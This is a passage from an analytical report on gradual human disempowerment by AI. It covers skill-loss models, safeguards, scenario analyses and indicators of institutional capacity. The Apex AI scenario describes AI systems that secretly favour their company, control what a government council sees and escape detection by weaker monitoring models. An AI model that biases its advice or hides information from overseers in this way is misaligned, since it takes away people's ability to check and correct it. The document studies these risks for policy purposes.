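The model by Park and colleagues, in which learning takes both practice and existing skill, does let people recover. If H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and D is the share of tasks people delegate, then

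dH/dt = L(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − F·H·D,

where L is the speed of learning and F the speed of forgetting. The small number ε stands for what a society can relearn from when nobody has the skill any more, such as textbooks and training programmes.

With ε at 0.01, relearning starts extremely slowly. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to get it back. Their sensitivity test makes this look too pessimistic. Raising ε twenty-five-fold, to 0.25, shortened recovery less than threefold, from 78 time units to 28, because learning speeds up once it has begun. Children start out unable to do arithmetic and learn it in a few years, provided somebody can teach them.

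Their second equation describes a problem that is harder to reverse, in which delegation grows whenever the AI is better than the people. A society that began to relearn with the AI still available would be constantly tempted to hand the work back. People could recover the skill but would keep choosing not to, unless something stopped them from delegating. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting, but that the sudden threshold in their results follows from the form of the equations and has not been tested.

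In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, has to know how bonds work and how much risk she can bear. Studying teaches her both, and some of her general knowledge reaches other people, a benefit she ignores when deciding how hard to study. An AI agent that tells her exactly what to buy removes much of her reason to study. She makes better decisions today, but the community's stock of general knowledge stops growing and may shrink.

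The outcome depends on how accurate the advice is and how readily people give up studying. If they give it up readily, there can be two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. A country that had slid into the second could escape with a large enough burst of teaching. Once the advice passes a higher threshold of accuracy, the first state disappears, and the effect of any such burst fades. Collapse in this model requires particular conditions, whereas in Sahoo's equation the only way to avoid it is to delegate nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that some general knowledge survives if AI can produce new knowledge without people, and that better ways of pooling what people learn always make collapse less likely. They have not estimated how close any real profession is to the threshold.

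### Dealing with the problem when it appears

Davidson would put off most work on gradual disempowerment because he thinks a slow danger leaves time to understand it and respond. He adds that in the worst cases everyone would have an enormous incentive to solve the problem.

Governments have sometimes acted quickly against a slow danger. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals that caused it. A small number of companies made those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Carbon dioxide has been harder to control. Scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson about it in 1965, and the world's emissions from fossil fuels have more than tripled since, because billions of people benefit from burning them. Delegation to AI resembles the use of fossil fuels in that many people benefit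 from it.

It also differs from both because neither gas made legislators worse at reading scientific reports. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit answers colleagues who expect future aligned AI to solve the problem, though he is not replying to Davidson in particular. He thinks that by the time such AI exists, weaker systems will already have spread through the companies and governments that build it, reduced people's role there and changed what those institutions reward. He expects the new AI to serve those institutions, so nobody would have a privately run superhuman adviser that answered only to them.

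How much this matters depends on how fast institutions erode. Suppose governments need ten years to notice the problem and agree on a response. If institutions lose 5% of their capacity a year, they still have 60% when governments act. If they lose 17% a year, they have 16%. Nobody has measured the true rate, so neither side can say whether waiting is safe or fatal. AI might well cut the ten years to two. But officials who could no longer judge the AI's rescue plan would have to trust it, which is fine if the AI is honest but dangerous if it is slightly biased towards the institutions that built it. Davidson's objection is therefore much stronger if researchers have solved alignment.

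Even in that world, some measures cannot wait. A government that still has control can tax AI use in ten years about as easily as it can today, but it cannot hire experienced tax inspectors then if the last ones have retired without training anyone. It may also struggle to take back legal rights it has given away.

### Safeguards, their costs and who would evade them

Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum human presence in fields such as military operations, critical infrastructure and democratic government. The minimum would vary with how much each field needs legitimacy and the ability to reverse course. It would help keep power in human hands, because no AI coalition could win without people. But governments would have to pay the salaries, decisions would take longer, and people would make mistakes that an AI with better judgment would avoid.

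An agency could keep the required number of people and still defeat the purpose of the rule. An official who signs 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, so she is unlikely to object to any of them, but the agency can still blame her when one is wrong. An army that feared a faster enemy would have the strongest motive to reduce its human members to this role. The rule would therefore need a second one on time and workload, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a list of names.

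The people who remain must also be able to do the work. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The simplest test would be to switch the software off. A tax office could pick a random week each year, have its staff assess returns unaided, and publish how many they finished and how many they got wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that stopping one component may not stop the process it belongs to, and that a backup is useful only if it does not depend on whatever has failed. The test should therefore also cover the AI systems of the office's banks and suppliers. It would show very little if the staff used a different chatbot instead.

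The test reduces output because people are slower than software. If the office handles 1,000 returns a day with software and 100 without, a week of practice each year reduces its output by about 2%, while a day every week reduces it by 18%. The smaller amount may not preserve much skill. In simulations by Park and colleagues with very capable AI, average skill ended at 0.16 on their scale without any required practice and at 0.31 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks unaided. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still lost most of their skill. Practice on two tasks in five raised the figure to 0.53. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends a milder form of practice, in which airline pilots fly manually when their workload is low.

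Managers would benefit from holding the test in the quietest week and warning staff in advance. The software supplier would benefit if the test never happened, because a customer that cannot leave has to accept the next price rise. An outside auditor should therefore choose the date, and the contract should require the supplier to allow the interruption. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest keeping people learning in a different way, by deliberately making AI advice less precise. This would be very hard to enforce, because patients would want the more precise advice and some company would sell it to them.

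Tests reveal a shortage of expertise, but fixing it requires funding. Sahoo proposes that institutions working on long-term prevention have constitutionally protected budgets, which legislators could change only by a supermajority. In his simulation, this measure alone raises the threshold from about 18 years to 38, while a register for contesting decisions raises it to about 25. The model's faults also affect these figures, but the case for steady funding does not depend on them, because an institution can lose a specialist in a month and take ten years to train another.

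Protected budgets are hardest to defend in an emergency. During a pandemic, a finance minister would have to leave the flood forecasters' budget alone while hospitals ran short. In 1988 California's voters guaranteed the state's schools a minimum level of funding. Legislators have since suspended the guarantee more than once, which takes a two-thirds vote, and in bad years they have deferred payments to the next year's accounts. Protection would also shelter agencies that deserve to close, and it would take a decision away from the elected majority, which is itself a small loss of control. Agencies could also evade the rule by relabelling ordinary spending as prevention. A requirement to employ a certain number of people who pass the switch-off test would be harder to fake than a spending requirement.

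None of these measures helps much if AI systems come to own the things people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership of assets as a possible response, and Davidson would want a person to own any AI-run company unless there were strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned. Human ownership preserves a legal way to regain control, because an owner can dismiss a manager, whereas a government would have to confiscate property from an AI that owned itself. Restricting AI ownership would also mean losing whatever AI-owned companies would have added to the economy. If some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, the restriction would deny them a protection that people regard as basic.

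The most obvious way to evade a ban on AI-owned companies is to name a human owner who only signs papers and collects a fee. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law might already allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members left. Small countries could compete to register AI-owned firms, as some now compete to register ships and shell companies, and the firms' customers would gain from lower prices. Large economies could respond by refusing to enforce contracts for companies that cannot name a person who can replace the management. A legislature that limits AI ownership can relax the limit later, but if it drops the limit and changes its mind after AI-owned companies run the ports and power stations, it would depend on those companies to keep services running while it took them over.

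## Scenario analyses: what they describe and what they can show

No country has had AI-owned companies take over its ports, so a legislature that wanted to know the consequences would have no example to study. Researchers approach questions like this through scenario analysis, the study of possible futures as connected sequences of events. Some write stories, some run economic simulations, and some work out the chain of failures that would all have to happen for a given outcome to occur.

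### What a scenario is for

A forecast gives the chance that something will happen, while a scenario describes what would follow if it did. A hospital beside a river can use a forecast, such as a 30% chance of flooding, to decide whether to postpone operations. If the staff imagine a flood on a night when the bridge is closed, they may realise that their spare generator is in the basement, which is worth knowing even if no such night comes.

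The British government's science office, GO-Science, writes AI scenarios for policymakers and warns in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* that "they are not predictions". For an updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, GO-Science staff combined six influential and highly uncertain factors in different ways to produce five narratives. They deliberately left out any government response so that officials could test whether a policy held up in each narrative. Because the scenarios assume no government response, they are not evidence that governments will do nothing.

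Detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, although the two events can't happen together unless relations are suspended. Scenarios about AI contain many more details than the one the second group judged.

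### Elections that no longer matter

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described one such future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She assumes that AI can do nearly all paid work and that a few companies and governments have much better systems than everyone else. Each might have the equivalent of hundreds of millions of tireless workers. These companies and governments use their advantage mainly to turn the public against their opponents and to make deals with anyone who could obstruct them.

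In this scenario, America still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI systems run by big technology companies, and those systems favour candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over how much the state will hand out, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people read. This is power concentration, since people still make the decisions, but only a very small number of people.

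Like Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the scenario depends most on people losing the leverage their work gives them. Hadshar would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving now.

The part about candidates is weaker. Party officials largely chose American presidential candidates until the 1970s, and elections still mattered because the parties wanted different things. For elections to stop mattering, every serious party would have to depend on the same few companies, and any candidate who opposed those companies would have to lose. Hadshar answers that people may not understand what is happening, either because events move too fast or because powerful people are hiding them. Her scenario therefore depends on widespread confusion as well as lost wages.

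### Rule by one company's executives

In an article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a similar future, using specific dates and invented names. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its models start improving very quickly. Rivals, including some in China, follow within months. The American government, afraid of losing the race, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

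In this scenario, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but gives up because the council's economic models predict disaster if he blocks it. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, most of which are weaker versions of the two companies' models, hear that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize power openly, but they don't need to, because Apex's systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and control what other council members see.

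Apex holds only three of the nine votes, too few to pass a motion alone, but it has power because it controls the agenda. The scenario depends most on the assumption that Apex's systems secretly favour the company and that nobody can prove it, because weaker models miss the technical traces. One employee with the right documents could supply that proof and end the scenario in 2031.

The international part of the scenario is harder to believe. Chinese companies start only months behind, yet by 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. If the tripling began in 2029, it would require growth of about 20% a year. Hadshar does not explain why countries with nearly equal AI, or with the money to rent it, would stagnate. She calls the scenario very stylised and says things could go many other ways.

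### A collapse after many small failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario, set in 2040, that ends in catastrophe. It is called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. American-led and Chinese-led blocs run separate financial systems. Fake material has made public argument almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and hackers can get into home systems through smart refrigerators.

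In Kasirzadeh's scenario, none of these problems would end civilisation alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of false stories have left people too suspicious of one another to cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that the attack does so much damage only because the earlier problems have used up society's ability to recover.

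Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the claim that nobody could rebuild. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can travel, but world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and was above its previous level a year later, so the pandemic is poor evidence that shocks are permanent. Kasirzadeh could say that the societies of 2040 would be weaker, as she assumes. But she also allows for partial recoveries along the way, and gives no particular reason why the last one should fail.

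Even if she is right, her scenario describes a collapse of civilisation more than human disempowerment, since the survivors would still control whatever was left. It is more useful as a guide to what to monitor. She suggests that bodies overseeing separate sectors share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks.

### Five futures for European policymakers

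*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the best systems, and each has two possible endings. Two of them start from nearly opposite assumptions but leave people in a similar position.

In "The Plateau", developers run out of good data, investors lose interest and small models spread. In the worse of its two endings, an American company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, and outsiders remove its safeguards. Criminals use the copies to attack shops and town governments. The United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from the companies that keep their models private.

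In "Big AI", by contrast, AI improves steadily but still needs human supervision. The cost of computing keeps new companies out, and a wave of fake videos pushes the United States to restrict downloadable models. A few American firms become dominant, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them.

The loss of downloadable models is central to both stories, because governments could otherwise use these models to avoid depending on foreign developers. This result appears under two different sets of assumptions, so it deserves more attention than events that occur in only one story. However, the same people wrote both stories, so both may have the same blind spots. A later report, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, compares all five scenarios and identifies 20 policies that perform well in each.

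One scenario in the set, "The Plateau", already has its dates wrong. It describes AI progress as largely stalled by late 2026, but AI agents became far better at Mazeika and colleagues' freelance projects between October 2025 and November 2026. Progress could still stall later.

Writers sometimes use scenarios to persuade. Juijn also co-wrote a novelistic account of a European Commission official whose superiors won't take AI seriously. He said in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that it was meant to "wake up the European continent". A reader should judge such a story by whether its steps make sense, since its authors chose the events for their effect.

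### Wages that rise and then collapse

Hadshar assumes that most people will lose their bargaining power at work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how that might happen. They divide all work into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising.

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Tasks depend on one another, as a restaurant needs both cooking and serving, so cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the workers they replace compete for those tasks, which pushes pay down. Investment helps workers because the remaining human tasks are worth more when there are more machines. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

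With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage is

w = 0.5(1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)²,

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) per worker. Φ starts at 0.608 and K at 4.6. The formula holds until Φ/(1 − Φ) reaches K. After that, people compete directly with machines for the same tasks, and the wage stays at 0.5, about 36% of its starting level.

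| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same (start = 100) | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

If nobody invests, wages reach the floor when machines can do 82% of tasks. Doubling the capital postpones this until machines can do about 90%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep pace. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines get there in five years, the collapse comes after about three. In the fourth, a burst of automation is followed by a long series of harder tasks. Wages collapse, but start to grow again around the ninth year, when investment catches up.

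The 20-year and five-year dates are inputs taken from a range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave in May 2023. The main result, that wages can collapse while plenty of human tasks remain, depends on investment being unable to keep up, not on those dates.

When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and reach the floor after 25, even at the ordinary pace of automation. But wages in the model can keep growing after machines are able to do everything if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. The minimum human presence that Moon and Boudreaux recommend could therefore support wages as well as human control, but only if it covered many jobs.

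The model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, that household becomes enormously rich, in an economy that eventually grows by 18% a year, so the model does not show anyone losing power. To reach the America Hadshar describes, one must also assume that most people own very little and that the owners don't share. The simulation supports her account of wages but does not cover elections.

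### Chains of failures

A third approach, taken from the study of accidents, is to list the barriers between an ordinary situation and a disaster and ask how each could fail. Sienicki and Sienicki do this for the steps from delegation to permanent disempowerment, but they give no probabilities. An example with invented numbers shows how much can go wrong when analysts add them.

Suppose there are five steps:

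1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of officials and managers.
2. Governments and firms give it real authority.
3. People lose influence as a result.
4. Voters, courts and protesters fail to reverse this.
5. The means of reversing it disappear.

If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all five is about 17%. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still think the whole scenario unlikely. The total rises to about 59% if each step has a 90% chance, and falls to about 3% if each has a 50% chance. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenario. Ten steps at 70% give less than 3%, so a sceptic can lower the total by splitting steps, and a believer can raise it by merging them.

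The multiplication is correct only if each 70% assumes the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate the steps separately, and if the steps share a cause, the true figure can be much higher. Suppose there is an even chance that the great powers fall into an intense AI race, and that each step has a 95% chance in a race and a 45% chance without one. Each step considered alone still has a 70% chance, the average of the two. But all five steps happen 77% of the time in a race and 2% without one, so the overall chance is about 40%.

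There may also be several routes to the same end, for example through the economy, the state and culture. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%. But the routes probably share some steps. If all three need the fifth step, the loss of any way back, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%.

| Assumption | Chance of permanent disempowerment |
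|---|---|
| One route, five steps at 70% | 17% |
| One route, with an AI race as a common cause | 40% |
| Three independent routes | 42% |
| Three routes that share the last step | 39% |
| The same, with one route closed | 30% |
| The same three routes, with the last step cut to 35% | 20% |

In the last two rows, closing one route completely reduces the risk by about a quarter, while halving the chance of the shared last step halves the risk. This suggests that the most useful measures are those that keep recovery possible whatever caused the loss, such as Moon and Boudreaux's proposal to assess whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. But these measures have to work when everything else has failed. A backup tax office that ran on the same cloud service as the main one would leave the chance of the last step close to 70%.

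### Scenarios without opponents

The fourth step gives voters, courts and protesters one chance to act, and only after people have lost influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios generally treat people as onlookers. He examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that all the feedback in them makes matters worse. Blackouts increase distrust, for example, and distrust delays repairs. Nobody in these scenarios looks at what is happening, objects and organises.

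He thinks these scenarios leave out several things that a realistic one needs. One is interpretation, because people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Predictions about AI could similarly change what people do, and might prevent the futures they describe. Another is mobilisation, since people whose income depends on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who have lost jobs or independence might form a movement against them. Feelings could divide people along similar lines, since some would become attached to AI companions and others would resent being told what to do by a machine.

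Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the United States, China and the European Union have different laws and handle unemployment differently. Other writers describe a single path. The difference affects whether a loss could become permanent, because a country that lost control could learn from, or get help from, one that had not.

Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI progress transforms everything. A social singularity happens when people expect that point and react so strongly that they redirect AI development, possibly before the technology arrives.

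His criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt but expect AI policing to defeat it, which he could dispute. Scenario writers may also leave out resistance for the same reason GO-Science leaves out policy, to see what resisters would face. But in *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations also concludes from its own exercise that people "consistently" underexamine the potential for resistance.

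### What resistance achieved in 1830

One of Jedlička's examples is the Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken the work they relied on in winter. The riots began in Kent in the summer of 1830 and spread across southern and eastern England within months. Labourers also sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", burned haystacks and demanded higher wages. The government tried almost 2,000 people, hanged 19 and shipped nearly 500 to Australia.

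Jedlička says that the direct effects of such movements were often short-lived. These labourers did somewhat better. Many farmers gave up their machines, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose book he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The riots also had a political effect. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament widened the franchise the next year. But the new voters were mostly middle-class men. Farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, and mechanised threshing eventually became universal.

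This supports Jedlička's claim that people fight back and that doing so can change events in unplanned ways. It also shows why fighting back might fail against advanced AI. The labourers had leverage because farmers lived among them, owned haystacks that burned easily and needed their labour at harvest. An AI company's computers may be under guard in another country, and the company may not need anything from people nearby.

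In a later case, opponents of nuclear power won outright. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a nuclear power station that the government had already built at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Neighbouring Germany and Switzerland ran nuclear plants for decades afterwards, which fits Jedlička's expectation that countries diverge. Austria could do without the plant because it had plenty of hydroelectric power and could import the rest. A country that refused AI while its rivals used it for everything might lose much more, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition is largely about that loss.

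Jedlička concedes that governments can suppress unrest and come out stronger, and that events might follow the gradual story for years before people revolt. He also admits that he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for writing scenarios. His critique is therefore a reason to lower the estimates, but it doesn't establish by how much. In the five-step chain, if the chance of an effective backlash lowered the probability of each step from 70% to 60%, the total probability would fall from 17% to 8%.

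### Personal estimates and shorter timelines

There is no record of past cases from which to calculate how likely any of these futures is, so the figures researchers give are personal judgements. Davidson, for example, judged a loss of power by everyone to be about ten times less likely than the main alternatives. Such figures show what a well-informed person believes and help identify where people disagree, but averaging them does not produce a measurement.

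Estimates of when AI will become capable enough have more evidence behind them, but they still depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When they were asked the similar-sounding question of when AI could automate all occupations, their 50% date was 2116.

Forecasts have also moved sharply earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, concluded in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author who expected such AI soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main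 evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If they are right, the breakthrough that Hadshar's fictional scenario places in 2029 will probably come sooner.

This does not shorten every scenario by the same amount. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and a system that could run a tax office in 2028 will not run one until somebody signs a contract, changes the rules and moves the records. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. In gradual scenarios, much of the time goes into changes in law, habit and trust, which could still take decades even if they start sooner.

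If machines became able to do nearly everything within five years, scenarios about wages would change the most, because firms can adopt software faster than governments can. Korinek and Suh's fast case would then be a better guide than their 20-year one. Scenarios about forgotten skills would be less worrying at first. Sahoo's simulated institutions take 15 to 20 years to lose their expertise, whereas a government that handed its tax office to AI in 2029 and regretted it in 2032 could still rehire most of the old staff.

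Faster progress also weakens Davidson's case for waiting, because he expected a slow danger to leave time to understand it. Opponents would have less time to organise too, although they might start earlier if they believed the forecasts. The AI Futures Project made an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. If fear of what was forecast for 2027 caused such a slowdown, that would be a social singularity in Jedlička's sense, and the forecast would have helped to prevent what it predicted.

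## Institutional capacity and the indicators proposed for it

Institutional capacity is an institution's ability to understand problems, decide on them, act, and revise its decisions. A government that hands its tax office to AI in 2029 could still rehire most of the old staff in 2032, but only if somebody notices in time that it needs them. Ministers and taxpayers might not notice, because they mostly see the service, which may be excellent, and capacity is much harder to see.

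### Capacity and performance

Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers and takes 40 days on average to settle a claim. It buys an AI system, and four years later claims take two days, complaints have halved and 30 caseworkers remain. Every performance measure has improved. Then the supplier triples its price. The remaining staff could handle about 15% of the claims by hand, and none of them knows how the software applies the eligibility rules. A new minister who wants to change those rules has to ask the supplier whether it can be done. The office can still settle claims, but it has lost much of its ability to understand and change how it settles them.

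An institution can depend on a supplier without losing capacity. A hospital buys its electricity, but it keeps a generator and can switch to another company. If the benefits office could move to a rival AI system within a month, and its staff could tell whether the new system applied the rules correctly, 30 people might be enough. Capacity therefore depends on an office's realistic alternatives and doesn't require the ability to work without tools.

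National data show that performance and capacity can move separately even without AI. Democracy News Alliance's *Good news, bad news* (2026) describes the latest Berggruen Governance Index, which gives 145 countries scores out of 100. Between 2000 and 2023, the average score for public goods, such as healthcare, schools and infrastructure, rose from 58 to 69, and 135 countries improved. The average for state capacity rose only from 48 to 49, with 56 countries up and 57 down. Helmut Anheier, who leads the project, said at its launch that "there is considerable inertia" (Vietnam Investment Review, *Global Governance Report highlights future shock risks*, 2026). The index defines state capacity as the ability to tax, borrow and spend, control territory, run competent bureaucracies and administer predictable law. Under that definition, a country whose tax office could not survive without its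 software supplier might still score well.

MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which good advice from AI can reduce people's reasons to learn. In the model, modestly accurate AI leaves people better off overall, but when AI agents become very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better individual decisions. If the model is right, an agency that tracked only the accuracy of its AI would record its best figures when the long-run harm was greatest.

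The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, published a draft report on AI in regulatory enforcement (ACUS 2024). The report recommends looking beyond narrow risk assessments to what an agency "may be giving up through its growing reliance on AI".

### What a useful indicator needs

A useful indicator of institutional capacity changes before the capacity is lost. Counting the days on which a benefits office could not pay anyone would measure the loss accurately, but too late. The number of trainee caseworkers would fall years earlier.

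An indicator also has to measure the same thing every year. In 2015, many officials would have said in a survey that they did not use AI, although their spam filters and translation software relied on machine learning. If people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes ordinary, the reported use of AI could stay flat while actual use grows.

People will try to improve an indicator's score without improving what it measures. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and unusually many patients left the department in the last few minutes before the limit. An indicator of human control would have the same problem, especially if a company could lose a contract over a low score.

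An indicator of institutional capacity has to distinguish help from displacement, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. For example, one radiologist may use AI to read twice as many scans, while another approves scans that she can no longer read herself. A count of AI-assisted diagnoses does not distinguish these cases. Doing so requires finding out what each radiologist could do without the AI.

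*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation, its index is

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)].

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved with their original abilities and no adviser. E[V(t)] is the expected value of how things go for them from time t, after they have been using the adviser, judged by the aims they started with. A positive index means they are worse off than if they had never had the adviser. Good advice lowers the index, so it can be low even for someone who could no longer manage alone. The paper therefore also considers what the person can still secure by their own choices. Assessing an institution would require both figures too. The paper does not cover the case in which the adviser changes what the person wants.

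### How much AI does

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. National statistics offices could collect this figure, but they would have to decide what to count. Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims assessors, each paid $50,000 a year, with software that costs $1 million a year. Labour income falls by $50 million, spending on AI rises by $1 million, and the remaining $49 million goes to the insurer's owners or to customers through lower prices. Measured by payments, AI's share hardly changes, and it would shrink if the software became cheaper. Statisticians could instead value the software's work at the $50 million the assessors were paid, but once nobody does the job for pay, there is no current wage to use.

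Two other proposed indicators are the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. Companies would have to report both. If an insurance manager agrees with her software 98 times in 100, her company could tell a regulator that she makes the decisions and tell investors that the software does. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers for making false claims about their use of AI. Spending is easier to check because payment systems record who approved what, although one approval could cover 10,000 payments.

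Official counts would also miss AI that staff use on their own initiative. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which reports a survey of 60 economies, found that government adoption is often informal and limited to individual tasks. It warns that risks from "shadow AI" are growing as officials' access to these tools outpaces formal guidance.

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely seen content comes mainly from AI. Platforms could do this, as could researchers with detection software, but the detectors may get worse as AI writing gets better. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 popular posts, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones would flag 135 posts, or 13.5%. If AI later wrote 300 of the 1,000 and the detector caught only 30% of them, while still wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones, it would flag 125 posts, or 12.5%.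 The published figure would fall even though AI's real share had tripled. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a person had decided what to say and used AI to polish the wording.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose testing how well new AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasively and invent ideologies. A developer could run these tests before releasing a model, so they would give very early warning. But they measure only what a model could do to people, so they can't show whether people have lost any influence.

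Kulveit and colleagues' political measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. Anyone could count the words and cross-references in published laws, and the records go back centuries. But laws were growing longer well before AI, and a short, simple law can hide a large transfer of control to AI, for example by stating that "the department shall pay whatever the system calculates." They also propose measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and recommend watching lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power.

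### Who decides, and how freely

Companies and governments test new AI models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, but rarely for their effect on how people make decisions together. Moon and Boudreaux want tests to detect when an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options. In his RAND interview, Boudreaux said the team was developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use with each new model.

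An auditor could recruit 100 panels of volunteers to choose between two budgets, A and B, with an AI assistant that favours A in half of the panels and B in the other half. If 35 of the 50 panels choose A when the assistant favours A, and 15 of 50 choose A when it favours B, the assistant's preference has changed the result by 40 percentage points. If budget B contains a serious arithmetical error, the auditor can also see how many panels choose B when the assistant favours it. This audit would separate useful advice from undue influence better than any count of AI use.

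Audits that test a model with volunteers may not show how officials would use it. The same model may also draft letters in one ministry and rank every claim in another, and auditors would have to assume one of these uses. Governments would therefore also need to track what happens in real institutions.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend recording the human composition of decisive coalitions over time. An institution's own secretariat could do this from its rules and minutes, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the result among its measures of AI risk. The records would be comparable over decades because voting rules change slowly. To capture agenda control as well, the secretariat would have to record which software drew up each shortlist, which would be the hardest entry to complete.

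Boudreaux suggested three trends to watch: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. Case-handling software can record overrides and time automatically. An auditor could read the scope of the AI's authority from contracts and internal rules, for example when an insurer raises the limit on automatic payments from $10,000 to $100,000. This would give early notice, because organizations change these rules before staff leave. It would not show whether the software's performance justified the wider authority.

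### Signs that an institution is forgetting

Sahoo proposes five signs that an institution is losing capacity, but leaves an analysis of all five to future work.

The first indicator is the ratio between the time people take to decide and the time the AI takes to recommend. He expects a rising ratio to predict lost capacity. Suppose an official spends two hours on a case and the software takes a minute, a ratio of 120. If a faster version takes six seconds, the ratio rises to 1,200, although the official works as before. If she then stops thinking about the cases and approves each one in 48 seconds, the ratio falls to 8. The time she spends on each case would be a better indicator than the ratio.

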